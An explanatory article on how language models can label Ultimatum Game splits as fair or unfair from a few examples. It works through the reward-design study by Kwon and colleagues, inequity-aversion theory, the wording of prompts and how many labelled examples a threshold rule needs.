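# Language models as classifiers of fair and unfair outcomes, and how many labelled examples they need

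## Fairness judgements, the Ultimatum Game and few-shot prompting

A language model is a neural network that takes a passage of text and produces words that are likely to come next. People can use one to classify outcomes as fair or unfair. They give it a description of an outcome, such as how two people divided some money, and a criterion for deciding whether the outcome is fair, and the model outputs a verdict. For example, if the criterion is that each side must get at least 30%, and one person took $80 of $100 and left $20 for the other, the correct verdict is "unfair". People can convey the criterion by writing it out, by naming it, or by showing the model a few cases with their verdicts and leaving it to extend the pattern.

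Much of the research on fairness in machine learning is about whether a system's own decisions treat groups of people equally, for instance whether a lending model turns down women more often than men with the same finances. This is separate from whether a model can accurately judge if a division of money is fair, and a model could do well on one and badly on the other.

### The Ultimatum Game

Such verdicts are easiest to test on outcomes simple enough that nobody can dispute the right answer once the criterion is fixed. The Ultimatum Game, a bargaining experiment from economics, has outcomes this simple. Werner Güth and two of his students published the first experiment with it in 1982.

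The Ultimatum Game has two players, a Proposer and a Responder. Suppose the experimenter gives the Proposer $10, and the Proposer offers the Responder $3. If the Responder accepts, the Proposer keeps $7 and the Responder gets $3. If the Responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. The Responder can't make a counter-offer, and the game ends after one round.

*More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013) defines the game as follows. The Proposer divides a sum *p* into a share *x* for himself and *y* for the Responder, so *x* + *y* = *p*. The Responder then chooses *δ*, which is 1 if she accepts and 0 if she rejects, and the payoffs are *δx* and *δy*. A Responder who cares only about her own money accepts any positive offer, even one cent, because rejecting it leaves her with nothing. She is indifferent only if the offer is zero. A Proposer who anticipates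 this will offer the smallest amount he can.

That prediction requires slightly more than equilibrium, which is a pair of plans where neither player can gain by changing only their own. Suppose the Responder plans to accept $4 or more and reject anything less, and the Proposer offers exactly $4. The Proposer would earn nothing by offering less and keep less by offering more, and the Responder can't gain by changing her plan. These plans are therefore also an equilibrium, and similar plans support any other division of the $10. Game theorists discard such equilibria because the Responder's plan includes rejecting offers like $3, which would only hurt her if they were made. Once those plans are excluded, the Responder accepts every positive offer.

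A threshold rule calls a split unfair when the receiver's share or payoff falls below a fixed value. Standard theory discards the plan to reject such splits as an empty threat, but many people carry it out.

### What people do

Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003), in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, pooled 75 results from 37 papers and 25 countries. Proposers offered 40.4% of the money on average, and Responders rejected 16.2% of offers. Most Proposers are not stingy, so this rejection rate is a poor guide to how Responders treat low offers. Güth and Kocher report that Responders almost always accept offers of 40% to 50%, but that acceptance drops as offers shrink and approaches zero quite quickly below 20%. A few Responders even reject offers of more than half.

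People disagree about whether to accept offers of around 30%. In the 1982 experiment, one Responder turned down 1.20 of 4 German marks, or 30%. CORE Econ's textbook unit *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* reproduces a comparison in which just over half of a group of Kenyan farmers accepted a 30% share, and the farmers rejected low offers more often than American students did.

The common interpretation of these rejections is that Responders would rather lose some money than be treated unfairly. Offers are harder to interpret, because a Proposer may offer 40% either because they value fairness or because they fear rejection. The Responder's choice is therefore better evidence of a fairness judgement than the Proposer's offer.

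Responders seem to judge an offer mostly by its share of the total, though the size of the total also matters. Oosterbeek and colleagues estimated that increasing the total by 48% lowers the rejection rate by about as much as raising the offered share by one percentage point. They also found that Responders in Asia rejected offers more often than Responders in the United States did, for offers of the same size.

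The line an individual draws between acceptable and unacceptable offers can also move. *The dynamics of responder behavior in ultimatum games* (Cooper and Dutcher, 2011) combined data from seven papers in which people played repeatedly against changing partners. With experience, Responders became more likely to accept high offers and more likely to reject low ones. They were also more likely to reject a given offer when the previous one had been larger. How players get their roles matters too. Güth and Kocher describe experiments in which players bought their roles at auction. Equal splits almost vanished, and Responders ended up with about a third of the total, consistent with the Proposer's role having cost about twice as much.

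The experiments therefore provide no single percentage that a classifier could use as the correct threshold. People disagree about whether an offer of 30% is fair, and the same person may judge it differently from one day to the next. A classifier meant to serve a particular user has to get the criterion from that user.

Some researchers have instead tested language models as players in the game. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play 38 games. Anthropic's models offered 40% to 50% in ultimatum games, close to the human average, while OpenAI's newest models in the sample offered less. These results describe how models play when they are given no criterion for fairness, so they don't show whether a model can apply someone else's.

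Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) came nearer to that question in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*. They told models to be greedy, fair or selfless and ran 2,700 games in which players split $10 over up to five rounds of offers. The models almost always picked a strategy whose description matched the instruction, such as proposing "greedily". But the shares that greedy and selfless players received did not match what the researchers expected from such people. A model can evidently choose the right word for a split without acting on it, which is a reason to measure fairness judgements directly.

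### Labels, prompts and rewards

A labelled example is a case paired with its correct verdict, such as "the Responder gets $2 of $10; unfair". The traditional way to build a classifier from labelled examples is supervised learning. The designer starts with a model whose output depends on adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure changes the weights in small steps until the outputs agree with the labels, and the designer then applies the trained model to new cases.

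A small network that starts from random weights contains no information about money or fairness, so it has to learn about both entirely from the labels. If a user's threshold is 30% and they have labelled an offer of 10% as unfair and one of 60% as fair, any cut-off between those two values fits the labels equally well, and the network could classify a new offer of 40% either way. Two more labels, at 25% and 35%, settle how to classify the 40% offer but not an offer of 30%. This criterion is very easy because the network has only one number to find. It could go wrong in many more ways when learning a style of negotiating or an everyday sense of what people deserve.

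In few-shot prompting, the user instead writes a few labelled examples into the model's input, known as the prompt, and adds the new case without its verdict. The model continues the text, and after several cases that each end in "yes" or "no", it is likely to produce another "yes" or "no". Its weights don't change, so whatever it picks up from the examples lasts only while they remain in the input. Serving another user therefore requires a different prompt but no new training.

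In zero-shot prompting, the user gives no examples and only describes or names the criterion, such as "an equal split". This takes the user even less work, but it requires that the user can describe the criterion or that the criterion has a name the model learned from its training text. The following sections use "prompted classifier" to mean a language model that gives fair-or-unfair verdicts with few-shot or zero-shot prompting.

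The remaining terms come from reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error. A program, called the agent, takes an action and receives a number, called the reward. Training then makes the agent more likely to repeat actions that earned high rewards. The reward function is the rule that assigns a reward to each action in each situation. For an agent that plays the Responder, the situation is the proposed split and the action is to accept or reject it. With a 30% threshold, rejecting an offer of 20% would earn 1 and accepting it would earn 0.

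Writing a reward function by hand is simple here but hard in nearly all other settings. If the function leaves something out, the agent may find a way to score well without doing what its designer wanted, which is called reward hacking. One alternative is to train a reward model on labels or comparisons so that it can score behaviour, and then train the agent on those scores. The reward model is trained by supervised learning, so it also needs a lot of data. A prompted classifier can do the same job if a short piece of code turns each "yes" into 1 and each "no" into 0.

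### Why anyone wants to do it with few labels

*Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) starts from the idea that people may find it easier to choose examples of what they want than to define it. A person may be unable to name 32.4% as the exact share she would be happy with, yet easily pick out the splits she would accept from a handful. Another example in the paper is software that negotiates salaries. A working mother fighting for a livable wage may want it to be stubborn, while a new hire who hopes for good relations with the company may want it to be versatile. It isn't obvious how to write a formula for "versatile", but most people could point to a conversation that shows it.

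The human experiments give this argument some support. In some of them, Responders decide whether to accept an actual offer. In others, they state in advance the lowest offer they would accept. Oosterbeek and colleagues found rejection rates about 13 percentage points higher when Responders had to commit in advance, after allowing for the size of the offers and other differences between the studies. Because this compares separate experiments, it cannot show that any one person's stated threshold would contradict their decisions. It does suggest that stated thresholds and judgements on real offers are not interchangeable, so someone who wants a classifier to match the judgements should probably collect judgements.

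Labelling takes people's time, and Kwon and colleagues argue that a model trained on labels needs large numbers of them to capture the nuances of what different users want. Each new user with a different criterion requires new data. They hope a few examples can be enough to show a language model which criterion the user has in mind because, they argue, its training text covers so much human behaviour that the model already contains commonsense expectations about people.

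Few-shot prompting saves the user work only if it doesn't create as much work elsewhere. Kwon and colleagues note that nobody knows in advance how much work it will take to word a prompt that gives reliable answers. Checking the classifier also requires labels, and a user who has put all ten of her labelled examples into the prompt has none left to check the verdicts on new cases. Researchers avoid this problem by choosing a criterion they can compute, which lets them mark any number of verdicts automatically, but they are then testing the kind of criterion that a user could have written down.

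In their central experiment, Kwon and colleagues at Stanford University and DeepMind showed a language model a few labelled splits from the Ultimatum Game and asked it to judge new ones. They used five criteria, which ranged from percentage and dollar thresholds to an exactly equal split. They then used the model's verdicts as rewards to train an agent in the Responder's role. As a supervised baseline, they trained a small network on the same examples. With ten examples, the two did about equally well. With one example, the language model remained highly accurate if the example came with a short written explanation, but the network did not. The researchers also tested criteria given by name in simple two-player games, and negotiating styles in a longer bargaining task. The language model was text-davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that newer models have long superseded. The OpenAI models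 in Affonso's 2026 sample, for example, run from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5.4. The 2023 accuracy figures therefore describe one early model, and the number of examples it needed cannot be used to estimate how many a current model needs.

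## Turning a fairness rule into a prompt and a yes-or-no label

Kwon and colleagues wrote five criteria for the Ultimatum Game, all simple enough for a computer to apply to any split. Each stands for an imaginary user who wants an agent to play the Responder for them, and each fixes which offers the agent should reject:

- any offer below 30% of the sum
- any offer below 60% of the sum
- any unfair offer that gives the Responder less than $10
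- any unfair offer that gives the Responder less than $100
- any offer that is not exactly 50% of the sum

The agent should accept all other offers. The paper illustrates the percentage rules with a hypothetical student who rejects offers below 30% and a wealthier person who rejects offers below 60%.

The two dollar rules are ambiguous because they apply to "unfair" offers, but the paper doesn't define that word separately from the dollar amount. In an equal split of $12, a Responder following the $10 rule would accept the $6 if "unfair" means less than half, but reject it if only the dollar amount matters. The dollar rules also need larger sums than the percentage rules do. With only $10 to divide, no offer can exceed $10, so a Responder following the $10 rule would reject nearly everything.

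A program can score well on the exactly-50% rule without learning anything about equality. Kwon and colleagues generated their splits at random, and the amounts in their published prompt run to the cent. If every division of $10 is equally likely, only about one in a thousand is exactly equal, so a program that rejected every offer would match the rule almost perfectly. The researchers report that both the language model and the supervised baseline judged every offer correctly under this rule, and they call the result trivial.

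### The label judges the Responder's action

Each labelled example in this experiment contains a split, the Responder's action, and a "yes" or "no" for whether that action was desirable. A "yes" therefore doesn't mean that the split was fair. With the 30% rule and $10 to divide, the labels come out like this:

| Offer to the Responder | If the Responder accepts | If the Responder rejects |
| --- | --- | --- |
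| $2 (unfair) | No | Yes |
| $5 (fair) | Yes | No |

Telling whether a split was fair requires both the label and the action. "Yes" means the split was unfair if the action was a rejection, and fair if it was an acceptance. Exactly one of the two actions is right for any split, so the label for rejecting an offer also determines the label for accepting it.

### Testing the rules against a theory of fairness

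Kwon and colleagues rely on the language model's knowledge of human behaviour, so it matters whether people are likely to hold these five criteria. The exactly-50% rule takes its name, "inequity aversion", from a theory that the economists Fehr and Schmidt published in 1999 in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*. In their model, some people dislike unequal outcomes enough to give up money to avoid them, and they mind having less than others at least as much as having more.

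If the Proposer gets *x* and the Responder gets *y*, the Responder's utility, which measures how good the outcome is for her, is

*U* = *y* − *a* · max(*x* − *y*, 0) − *b* · max(*y* − *x*, 0)

The first term is her own money. The second is a penalty for being behind, where max(*x* − *y*, 0) is the gap when the Proposer has more and zero otherwise. The third is a penalty for being ahead. The number *a* measures how much she dislikes being behind, and *b* measures how much she dislikes being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that *b* ≤ *a* and 0 ≤ *b* < 1, but set no upper limit on *a*.

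To find the lowest offer she will accept, set the sum to 1 and call her share *s*. If she rejects, both players get nothing and her utility is 0. If she accepts an offer below half, the Proposer gets 1 − *s*, so she is behind by (1 − *s*) − *s* = 1 − 2*s*. Her utility is then

*U* = *s* − *a*(1 − 2*s*) = (1 + 2*a*)*s* − *a*

She accepts if this is at least 0, which means that

*s* ≥ *a* / (1 + 2*a*)

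A selfish Responder has *a* = 0 and a threshold of zero, so she accepts any offer. Solving the formula for *a* gives *a* = *s* / (1 − 2*s*), so a threshold of 30% means *a* = 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. With $10 to divide, an offer of $3 leaves her $4 behind the Proposer. The penalty is 0.75 × $4 = $3, which cancels the money she receives.

An *a* of 0.75 is moderate. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a player who is behind will give up $1 if this costs the other player at least (1 + *a*)/*a* dollars. For *a* = 0.75 that is $2.33, which matches the ratio when a Responder rejects $3 and the Proposer loses $7. Fehr and Schmidt also use *a* = 4 as an example, and they think some participants in bargaining experiments behave as if they had values that high. The threshold at *a* = 4 is 4/9, or about 44%.

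The threshold rises with *a* but never reaches one half, because *a* / (1 + 2*a*) is always smaller than *a* / 2*a*, so no value of *a* produces the 60% rule. Disliking being ahead doesn't produce it either. If the Responder accepts an offer above half, she is ahead by 2*s* − 1, and her utility is *s* − *b*(2*s* − 1). Her lead can't be larger than her share, and *b* is less than 1, so the penalty is always smaller than her share. She therefore accepts every offer above half, including the $5.50 out of $10 that the 60% rule rejects.

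The exactly-50% rule fits the model only for offers below half, where it resembles a Responder with a very large *a*. She would need a value above 24.5 to reject an offer of 49%. Above half, the rule contradicts the model, in which nobody rejects. *On Inequity Aversion* (Fehr and Schmidt, 2009), the working-paper version of the article that Kwon and colleagues cite for this rule, notes that a Proposer in the model never offers more than 50%. Random splits include many offers above 50%, so the rule and the theory it is named after disagree on a large part of the test.

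The dollar rules don't fit the model either. Doubling both payoffs doubles every term in the utility function, so the threshold is the same percentage of any sum. A $10 minimum is 25% of $40, which requires *a* = 0.5, but only 10% of $100, which requires *a* = 0.125. In the experiments pooled by Oosterbeek and colleagues, people accepted slightly smaller shares of larger sums, but the effect was far weaker than a fixed dollar minimum would produce.

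Only the 30% rule matches what the model predicts for some person, but people may still hold the other criteria. CORE Econ describes experiments in Papua New Guinea in which Responders commonly rejected offers of more than half, perhaps because they disliked inequality even in their own favour or wanted to avoid the social debt that comes with a large gift. The limit of one half also depends on people comparing an offer with an equal split. Fehr and Schmidt defend this assumption for the laboratory, where strangers arrive as equals and get their roles at random. A Responder who believes she has earned two thirds of the money might use a different comparison.

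The economists Binmore and Shaked, who criticize the model, prefer to explain the experiments by social norms that people bring with them and that the framing of the game triggers. Such an account could fit all five rules, but Fehr and Schmidt object that it could fit any other result too, and so explains nothing. Their objection is serious for a scientist who wants to predict behaviour, but less so for the designer of a classifier, who only has to apply the user's criterion.

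The designer should still consider which rules are unusual. Suppose a language model labels every offer below 40% as unfair, regardless of the examples. If offers are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, it will agree with the 30% rule on 90% of them and with the 60% rule on 80%. High accuracy on a common rule may partly reflect the model's prior assumptions about people, so an unusual rule is a better test of whether it learned from the examples.

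### The four parts of the prompt

To get a verdict, Kwon and colleagues join four pieces of text into one prompt, send it to the language model and convert the reply into a number:

1. The researcher writes a task description that explains the game.
2. The user supplies labelled examples of what they want. A user whose criterion has a familiar name can give the name instead, which a later section covers.
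3. A short program, *f*, turns the new outcome into a sentence. For the Ultimatum Game, the outcome is the proposed split and the Responder's action.
4. The researcher adds a question that asks whether this outcome is what the user wants.
5. The language model reads all four pieces and produces a reply.
6. A second program, *g*, searches the reply for "Yes" or "No" and returns 1 or 0.

The paper calls *f* and *g* parsers, and the researchers wrote both by hand for each task. In symbols, with + for joining pieces of text, the whole procedure is

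label = *g*( LM( description + examples + *f*(split, action) + question ) )

where LM is the language model. Only the output of *f* changes from case to case. The user chooses the examples once, at the start, and the same text then serves for every verdict.

### A prompt with numbers

Kwon and colleagues released their prompts and code in an online repository, with a separate directory for each task. The paper also prints part of a ten-example prompt for the Ultimatum Game. It calls the players P1 and P2 instead of Proposer and Responder. In slightly different words, it runs:

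> P1 and P2 play the Ultimatum Game with $10. P1 suggests a way to divide the money, and P2 accepts or rejects it. If P2 accepts, they divide it that way. If P2 rejects, neither gets anything.
>
> P1 suggests $4.21 for P1 and $5.79 for P2. P2 rejects. An outcome is desirable if P2 punishes selfish behaviour by P1. Is this outcome desirable? No
>
> P1 suggests $1.28 for P1 and $8.72 for P2. P2 rejects. An outcome is desirable if P2 punishes selfish behaviour by P1. Is this outcome desirable? No
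>
> P1 suggests $9.78 for P1 and $0.22 for P2. P2 rejects. An outcome is desirable if P2 punishes selfish behaviour by P1. Is this outcome desirable? Yes
>
> [seven more examples]
>
> P1 suggests $9.21 for P1 and $0.79 for P2. P2 rejects. An outcome is desirable if P2 punishes selfish behaviour by P1. Is this outcome desirable?

The first paragraph is the task description, and the labelled examples follow it. The last paragraph contains the new outcome and the question, and stops where the answer should go. Under the 30% rule, P2 should reject anything below $3, so the correct continuation is "Yes" and *g* returns 1.

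The single-example prompt keeps only the $0.22 offer and adds a short explanation that compares $0.22 with $3 and concludes that P2 should reject it. A later section covers the effect of explanations.

For the 30% and 60% rules, the researchers used the same set of splits and changed only the labels. The labels for rejecting each of the four offers in the prompt follow directly from the rules:

| Offer to the Responder, out of $10 | 30% rule | 60% rule | Exactly-50% rule |
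| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $5.79 | No | Yes | Yes |
| $8.72 | No | No | Yes |
| $0.22 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $0.79 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Of these four offers, the 30% user and the 60% user disagree only on $5.79. If the other seven examples contained no offer between $3 and $6, the two users' prompts would differ by only one word, the label for $5.79.

### Where each step can fail

Kwon and colleagues tested the task description by removing it from the prompt. Labelling accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points on average with one explained example, but fell by 4.4 points with ten plain examples. They concluded that the description has no clear effect on performance.

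The numbers support that cautious reading. The test set had 50 splits, so each verdict counts for 2 percentage points, and the changes amount to about four verdicts in one direction and two in the other. For a classifier that is right 90% of the time, chance alone moves a score on 50 splits by about 4 points. The description might also be redundant, because each example already gives both players' amounts, which add up to $10, and mentions that P2 rejected the offer. The model would probably need the description more for a game that did not appear in its training text.

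**Examples.** The three printed examples fit any cut-off between $0.22 and $5.79, and the model may apply its own threshold within such a gap instead of the user's. Newer models use different thresholds when they play the Responder. In tests by the French computing laboratory LIRIS, GPT-4.5 accepted offers as low as 20%, Llama3.3 used a threshold of 30%, and Llama3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 rejected everything below 50%. A user with a 30% threshold whose examples left the range from 20% to 50% open might therefore get different labels from different models. The LIRIS tests gave no examples of a user's criterion, so they show the models' default thresholds but not how easily examples would change them.

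**Turning the outcome into text.** The language model can use only the information about the outcome that *f* includes in the text. Here *f* gives dollar amounts, so the model has to convert them to apply a user's percentage threshold. A 30% threshold is easy to convert when there is $10 to divide, but with $37.50 the model would have to work out that the cut-off is $11.25. The program could calculate the percentage and include it in the text, but the designer would already have to know that percentages matter to this user. The model also has to match each amount to the right player. If it confused P1 with P2, it would treat the $8.72 offer as a $1.28 offer and give the opposite label.

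Kwon and colleagues did not state the user's rule in the prompt, but their question defines a desirable outcome as one in which P2 punishes selfishness, which implies that P2 should reject low offers. This hint suits the 30% rule. It would work against the 60% rule if the researchers kept the same wording, because the correct label for rejecting an offer of $5.79 would be "Yes" even though P1 had kept the smaller share, which few people would call selfish.

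The question's wording also fits only rejections. If P2 accepts an equal split, that is the right choice under the 30% rule, but nobody has been selfish and P2 has punished nobody. The literal answer would be "No", and an agent trained on that answer would get no reward for accepting a fair offer. The four outcomes in the prompt don't have this problem because they are all rejections. Asking only about rejections and reversing the answer for acceptances would avoid it.

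Small changes of wording seem to matter less than this kind of mismatch. In their longer bargaining task, Kwon and colleagues replaced the word "stubborn" with "headstrong", "obstinate" and the rare "froward". Labelling accuracy averaged 91% with these synonyms, compared with 97% for the original word. They tested synonyms for only one negotiating style.

A setting called temperature controls how randomly a language model picks among likely next words. Kwon and colleagues set it to 0, so the model always picked the most likely word. This makes replies repeatable but not more accurate, so a model that mislabels a $4 offer will mislabel it again whenever it gets the same prompt. To make fewer queries, the researchers also collected the model's labels for the 50 test splits in batches, stored them and used them as rewards. Any wrong label therefore remained throughout an agent's training.

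Because the examples end in "Yes" or "No", the model nearly always replies in the same form. When it didn't, the researchers skipped the case in training and left it out of the accuracy figure, which can make the model look more accurate than it is. If a model gets 45 of 50 splits right, gets three wrong and gives two unreadable answers, its accuracy is 94% without the unreadable ones and 90% if they count as errors. The paper doesn't give the number of skipped cases, but the effect is small if they were rare.

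Examples that include explanations make the model's answer harder to parse. The explained example in the published prompt ends with the conclusion that the outcome is desirable, and it contains neither "Yes" nor "No". If the model copies that form, *g* has to search for "desirable" instead, without counting "not desirable" or "undesirable" as a match.

Even a correctly read yes-or-no answer doesn't show how unfair an offer is. Under the 30% rule, offers of $2.99 and $0.01 get the same label, although the user may mind the $0.01 offer far more. Kwon and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest using the probability that the model assigns to each word, so that a "Yes" with a low probability could count for less than one with a high probability.

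## How many labelled examples a fairness rule needs

Kwon and colleagues compared ten labelled examples with one. They generated ten splits at random, labelled them under each criterion, and used one of the ten for the single-example runs. They gave the language model and the supervised baseline the same examples, then tested both on another 50 random splits. They ran everything with three random seeds, the numbers that set a program's random choices.

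The language model and the baseline were about equally accurate with ten unexplained examples. With one example, the baseline got worse, and the language model stayed accurate only if the example came with an explanation. The paper's summary gives an average labelling accuracy in this game of 91% for the language model and 67% for the baseline. Most of that gap must come from the single-example runs, since the two were close with ten examples.

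"About equally accurate" is rough, because chance moves a score on only 50 splits by a few percentage points. Running more seeds doesn't remove that uncertainty if the 50 splits stay the same.

The baseline labelled its one example correctly under all five criteria, so a failure to learn that example does not explain its fall in accuracy. But a network could also label the example correctly by learning to give the same answer to everything. Under the 30% rule, a random example is unfair 30% of the time, and calling every new split unfair is then right 30% of the time. The other 70% of the time, the example is fair, and calling every new split fair is right 70% of the time. A learner that always repeats the verdict it saw therefore has an average accuracy of 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58%. Under the 60% rule, the average is 52%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

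Almost every random split gets the same verdict under the exactly-50% rule, so this crude strategy is nearly always right. One example was therefore enough for both systems to score 100%.

### Why ten examples are enough for a threshold

Kwon and colleagues did not find the tie at ten surprising, because the boundary between the two verdicts is simple. A hypothetical learner who already knows that the criterion is a threshold on the Responder's share, and that higher shares are fairer, only has to find the threshold. Her examples are shares drawn uniformly at random from 0 to 1. The threshold must lie between the highest share labelled unfair and the lowest share labelled fair, so she guesses the midpoint of that gap.

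If the true threshold is *t* and her guess is *g*, she misjudges only the splits between them. New splits are also spread evenly, so her error, the share of new splits she gets wrong, is |*g* − *t*|.

Three of the ten examples in the published prompt, offers of $0.22, $5.79 and $8.72 out of $10, happen to locate one user's 30% cutoff far more accurately than another's 60% cutoff. The estimated cutoff is the midpoint between the highest unfair offer and the lowest fair one. Under the 30% rule, only the $0.22 offer is unfair, so the estimate is $3.005, within a cent of the correct $3. Under the 60% rule, the $5.79 offer is unfair too, so the estimate is about $7.26, which misclassifies offers between $6 and $7.26, or about 13% of the range from $0 to $10.

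To find the average over many random draws, start at the true threshold and move outwards in both directions at the same speed. Sooner or later you reach an example on one side. The nearest example on the other side is some extra distance away, and the midpoint of the gap misses the threshold by half of that extra distance. When *n* examples land at random on a line of length 1, the next one is on average about 1/*n* further on, however far you have already gone. The expected error is therefore about

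1 / (2*n*)

This is 5% with ten examples and 2.5% with 20. The exact average with ten is slightly lower, about 4.5%, because shares have a minimum and a maximum.

The ends matter much more with a single example, so that case needs its own calculation. Take a true threshold of 0.3 and one random share *X*:

- With probability 0.3, *X* is below 0.3 and its label is "unfair". The gap runs from *X* to 1 and the guess is (1 + *X*)/2. On average *X* is 0.15, so the guess is 0.575 and the error is 0.275.
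- With probability 0.7, *X* is above 0.3 and its label is "fair". The gap runs from 0 to *X* and the guess is *X*/2, which can fall anywhere from 0.15 to 0.5. The average distance from 0.3 is (0.15²/2 + 0.2²/2) / 0.35, or about 0.089.

The expected error is 0.3 × 0.275 + 0.7 × 0.089 = 0.145, or 14.5%. Without any examples she would guess 0.5 and be wrong on 20% of splits, so one label helps a little. For a threshold of 0.6, one label makes her guess worse on average. Guessing 0.5 gives an error of only 10%, while one random example leads to an expected error of 13%. For instance, a "fair" label on an offer of 0.8 moves her guess from 0.5 down to 0.4.

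The single example in the published prompt, the $0.22 offer, is almost uninformative because any threshold above 2.2% fits it. The learner would guess 51% and be wrong on 21% of splits under the 30% rule, slightly worse than with no example. A language model that labels accurately after this prompt must have got the threshold from the explanation, which compares the offer with $3, rather than from the label.

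High accuracy with ten examples doesn't show whether the language model used knowledge of how people bargain or just matched numbers. A program that copies the verdict of the closest example would also be about 95% accurate with ten examples, without any concept of fairness or any information that higher offers are better. When it has examples on both sides of the threshold, it switches verdicts halfway between the nearest example on each side, so it makes the same guess as the learner above.

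### Guarantees against an unlucky draw

With ten random examples, the error averages 5%, but about one time in ten the midpoint is more than 10 percentage points from the true threshold. A user who labels only one set of examples may care more about that risk than about the average.

Learning theory has a standard way to bound the number of labelled examples needed. Let *e* be the error the user will tolerate and *d* the risk of exceeding *e* that she will accept. For a worst-case bound, we assume the learner may pick any threshold that fits the labels, even one at the edge of the gap between the examples labelled fair and those labelled unfair.

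1. The learner can be off by more than *e* only if no example fell within *e* below the true threshold, or none fell within *e* above it.
2. One random example misses a given strip of width *e* with probability 1 − *e*. All *n* examples miss it with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−*en*).
3. There are two strips, so the risk is at most 2 · exp(−*en*).
4. Requiring this to be no more than *d* gives *n* ≥ ln(2/*d*) / *e*.

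For an error of at most 10% with 95% confidence, *e* is 0.1 and *d* is 0.05. The bound is ln(40) / 0.1 = 36.9, so 37 examples are enough. Lowering the maximum error to 5% raises the bound to 74 examples. With ten examples, the same formula guarantees only that the error is at most 37%.

These numbers overstate how many examples a sensible learner needs, because it doesn't choose the edge of the gap. The midpoint learner needs only about 14 examples to stay within 10% error with 95% confidence. But the worst-case bound also covers offers that are not spread evenly, as long as the examples and the new cases come from the same source and *e* is the share of cases the learner gets wrong.

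### Choosing the examples instead of drawing them

Most random examples don't help a learner find the cutoff between unfair and fair offers. Once the learner knows that 25% is unfair and 50% is fair, a label for an offer of 80% adds no information. If the learner can choose which split to ask about, it should pick the middle of the remaining gap, because either answer cuts the gap in half.

For a user with a 30% threshold, the questions would go like this:

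| Offer | Verdict | Remaining gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | Fair | 0% to 50% |
| 25% | Unfair | 25% to 50% |
| 37.5% | Fair | 25% to 37.5% |
| 31.25% | Fair | 25% to 31.25% |

Her guess is now 28.1%, about 2 points too low. After *k* labels the gap is 1/2ᵏ wide, so the midpoint can be off by at most 1/2ᵏ⁺¹. Four labels keep the error below 3.2% for every threshold. Three would allow up to 6.25%, so four is the fewest that guarantee an error below 5%. If the examples are chosen at random, it takes about ten labels to bring the average error down to 5%, and 74 to be 95% confident of reaching 5% in the worst case.

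A user who knew her threshold could convey it with two examples, an unfair one at 29% and a fair one at 31%. But Kwon and colleagues wanted examples to help people who can't name a percentage. Such a user could still find her threshold by repeatedly halving the gap between fair and unfair examples, though a program would have to ask the questions in order, since each depends on the previous answer. Kwon and colleagues instead wrote their prompts with a fixed set of examples.

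This method is also sensitive to mistakes. Suppose the same user calls 50% unfair by mistake on the first question. The program will never ask about anything lower. She then correctly calls 75%, 62.5% and 56.25% fair, and the program settles on 53%, which is 23 points too high. With random examples, her labels might contradict each other, such as an unfair 50% and a fair 40%, which would reveal the mistake.

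### Where real fairness rules are harder

All of these numbers assume one feature, one fixed threshold and correct labels. Few everyday fairness judgements are like that.

A classifier can misjudge offers when the stakes differ from those in its labelled examples. The published prompt for the 30% rule divides $10, so its labels fit a 30% threshold and a $3 minimum equally well. If the classifier then had to judge splits of $100, the two rules would disagree on every offer from $3 up to $30. More examples with $10 wouldn't help. The user would have to label splits of other sums, including offers on which the rules disagree. An offer of $20 out of $100 would distinguish them because it meets the $3 minimum but falls below 30%, while an offer of $40 is fair under both.

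Each additional yes-or-no feature can double the number of labelled examples needed. A user's threshold might depend on whether the Proposer earned the money, whether the Responder is poor, and whether the two are friends. These three facts describe eight situations, and each could have its own threshold. A learner that assumes nothing about how the thresholds are related needs about ten random examples for each situation, or about 80 in total, to get back to a 5% error. With ten such facts, there are 1,024 situations, and the learner would need over 10,000 examples.

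Thresholds in real situations are surely related, and a language model could save the most labels by using those relationships. If it has learned from its training text that people expect a bigger share when they have done the work, it can carry a threshold from one situation to another without ten new examples. The Ultimatum Game experiment can't test this because its rules depend on so few factors.

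Labels can also be wrong or inconsistent. If a user mislabels one split in ten at random, the chance that ten examples are all labelled correctly is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Real mistakes are probably concentrated near the threshold, where the user is least sure and where labels are most useful for learning her rule. Her standard may also change as she labels. In the repeated games that Cooper and Dutcher analysed, people were more likely to reject an offer if the previous one had been larger, so the order in which a user sees the splits could affect her labels.

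Low offers are rare in real games. Proposers in the experiments pooled by Oosterbeek and colleagues offered about 40% on average. Ten offers taken from real games might include only one or two below 30%, or none. A classifier built from them would have a poorly placed threshold, yet could still score well on similar games because the offers it misjudges are rare. A user who mainly wants protection from bad offers would do better to deliberately include some among the labelled examples.

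### What longer prompts do for accuracy

The derivations apply to a learner that makes full use of every label. Language models don't reliably do that, and how much they gain from extra examples depends on the task. The most useful recent evidence comes from classification tasks unrelated to fairness.

In *Seeing the Unseen*, Wu, Guo and Mi (2026) classified search-engine text and Twitter posts as either illegal promotion, such as adverts for drugs or gambling, or harmless content. They put 0, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 random examples into the prompt and averaged the results over ten random seeds. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, improved steadily up to 32 examples, then levelled off. Two models from Microsoft's Phi-3 family were more erratic, with a sudden jump between 16 and 32. Wu and colleagues conclude that 16 to 32 examples are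 enough for a two-way decision like this one.

When the models sorted texts into 12 illegal categories and a harmless one, accuracy was still rising at 128 examples. A fair-or-unfair verdict is a two-way decision, so the lower number is the closer comparison. A designer who wants the classifier to name the reason an outcome was unfair, or to grade how unfair it was, should expect to need more examples.

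The words used as labels also mattered. When the labels did not describe the categories, the share of harmless texts that the model wrongly flagged rose from 8% to 42%. The model evidently uses the meaning of the labels, as well as the examples, to work out which distinction to make. It should therefore need fewer examples with the labels "fair" and "unfair" than with "A" and "B", though Wu and colleagues did not test fairness labels.

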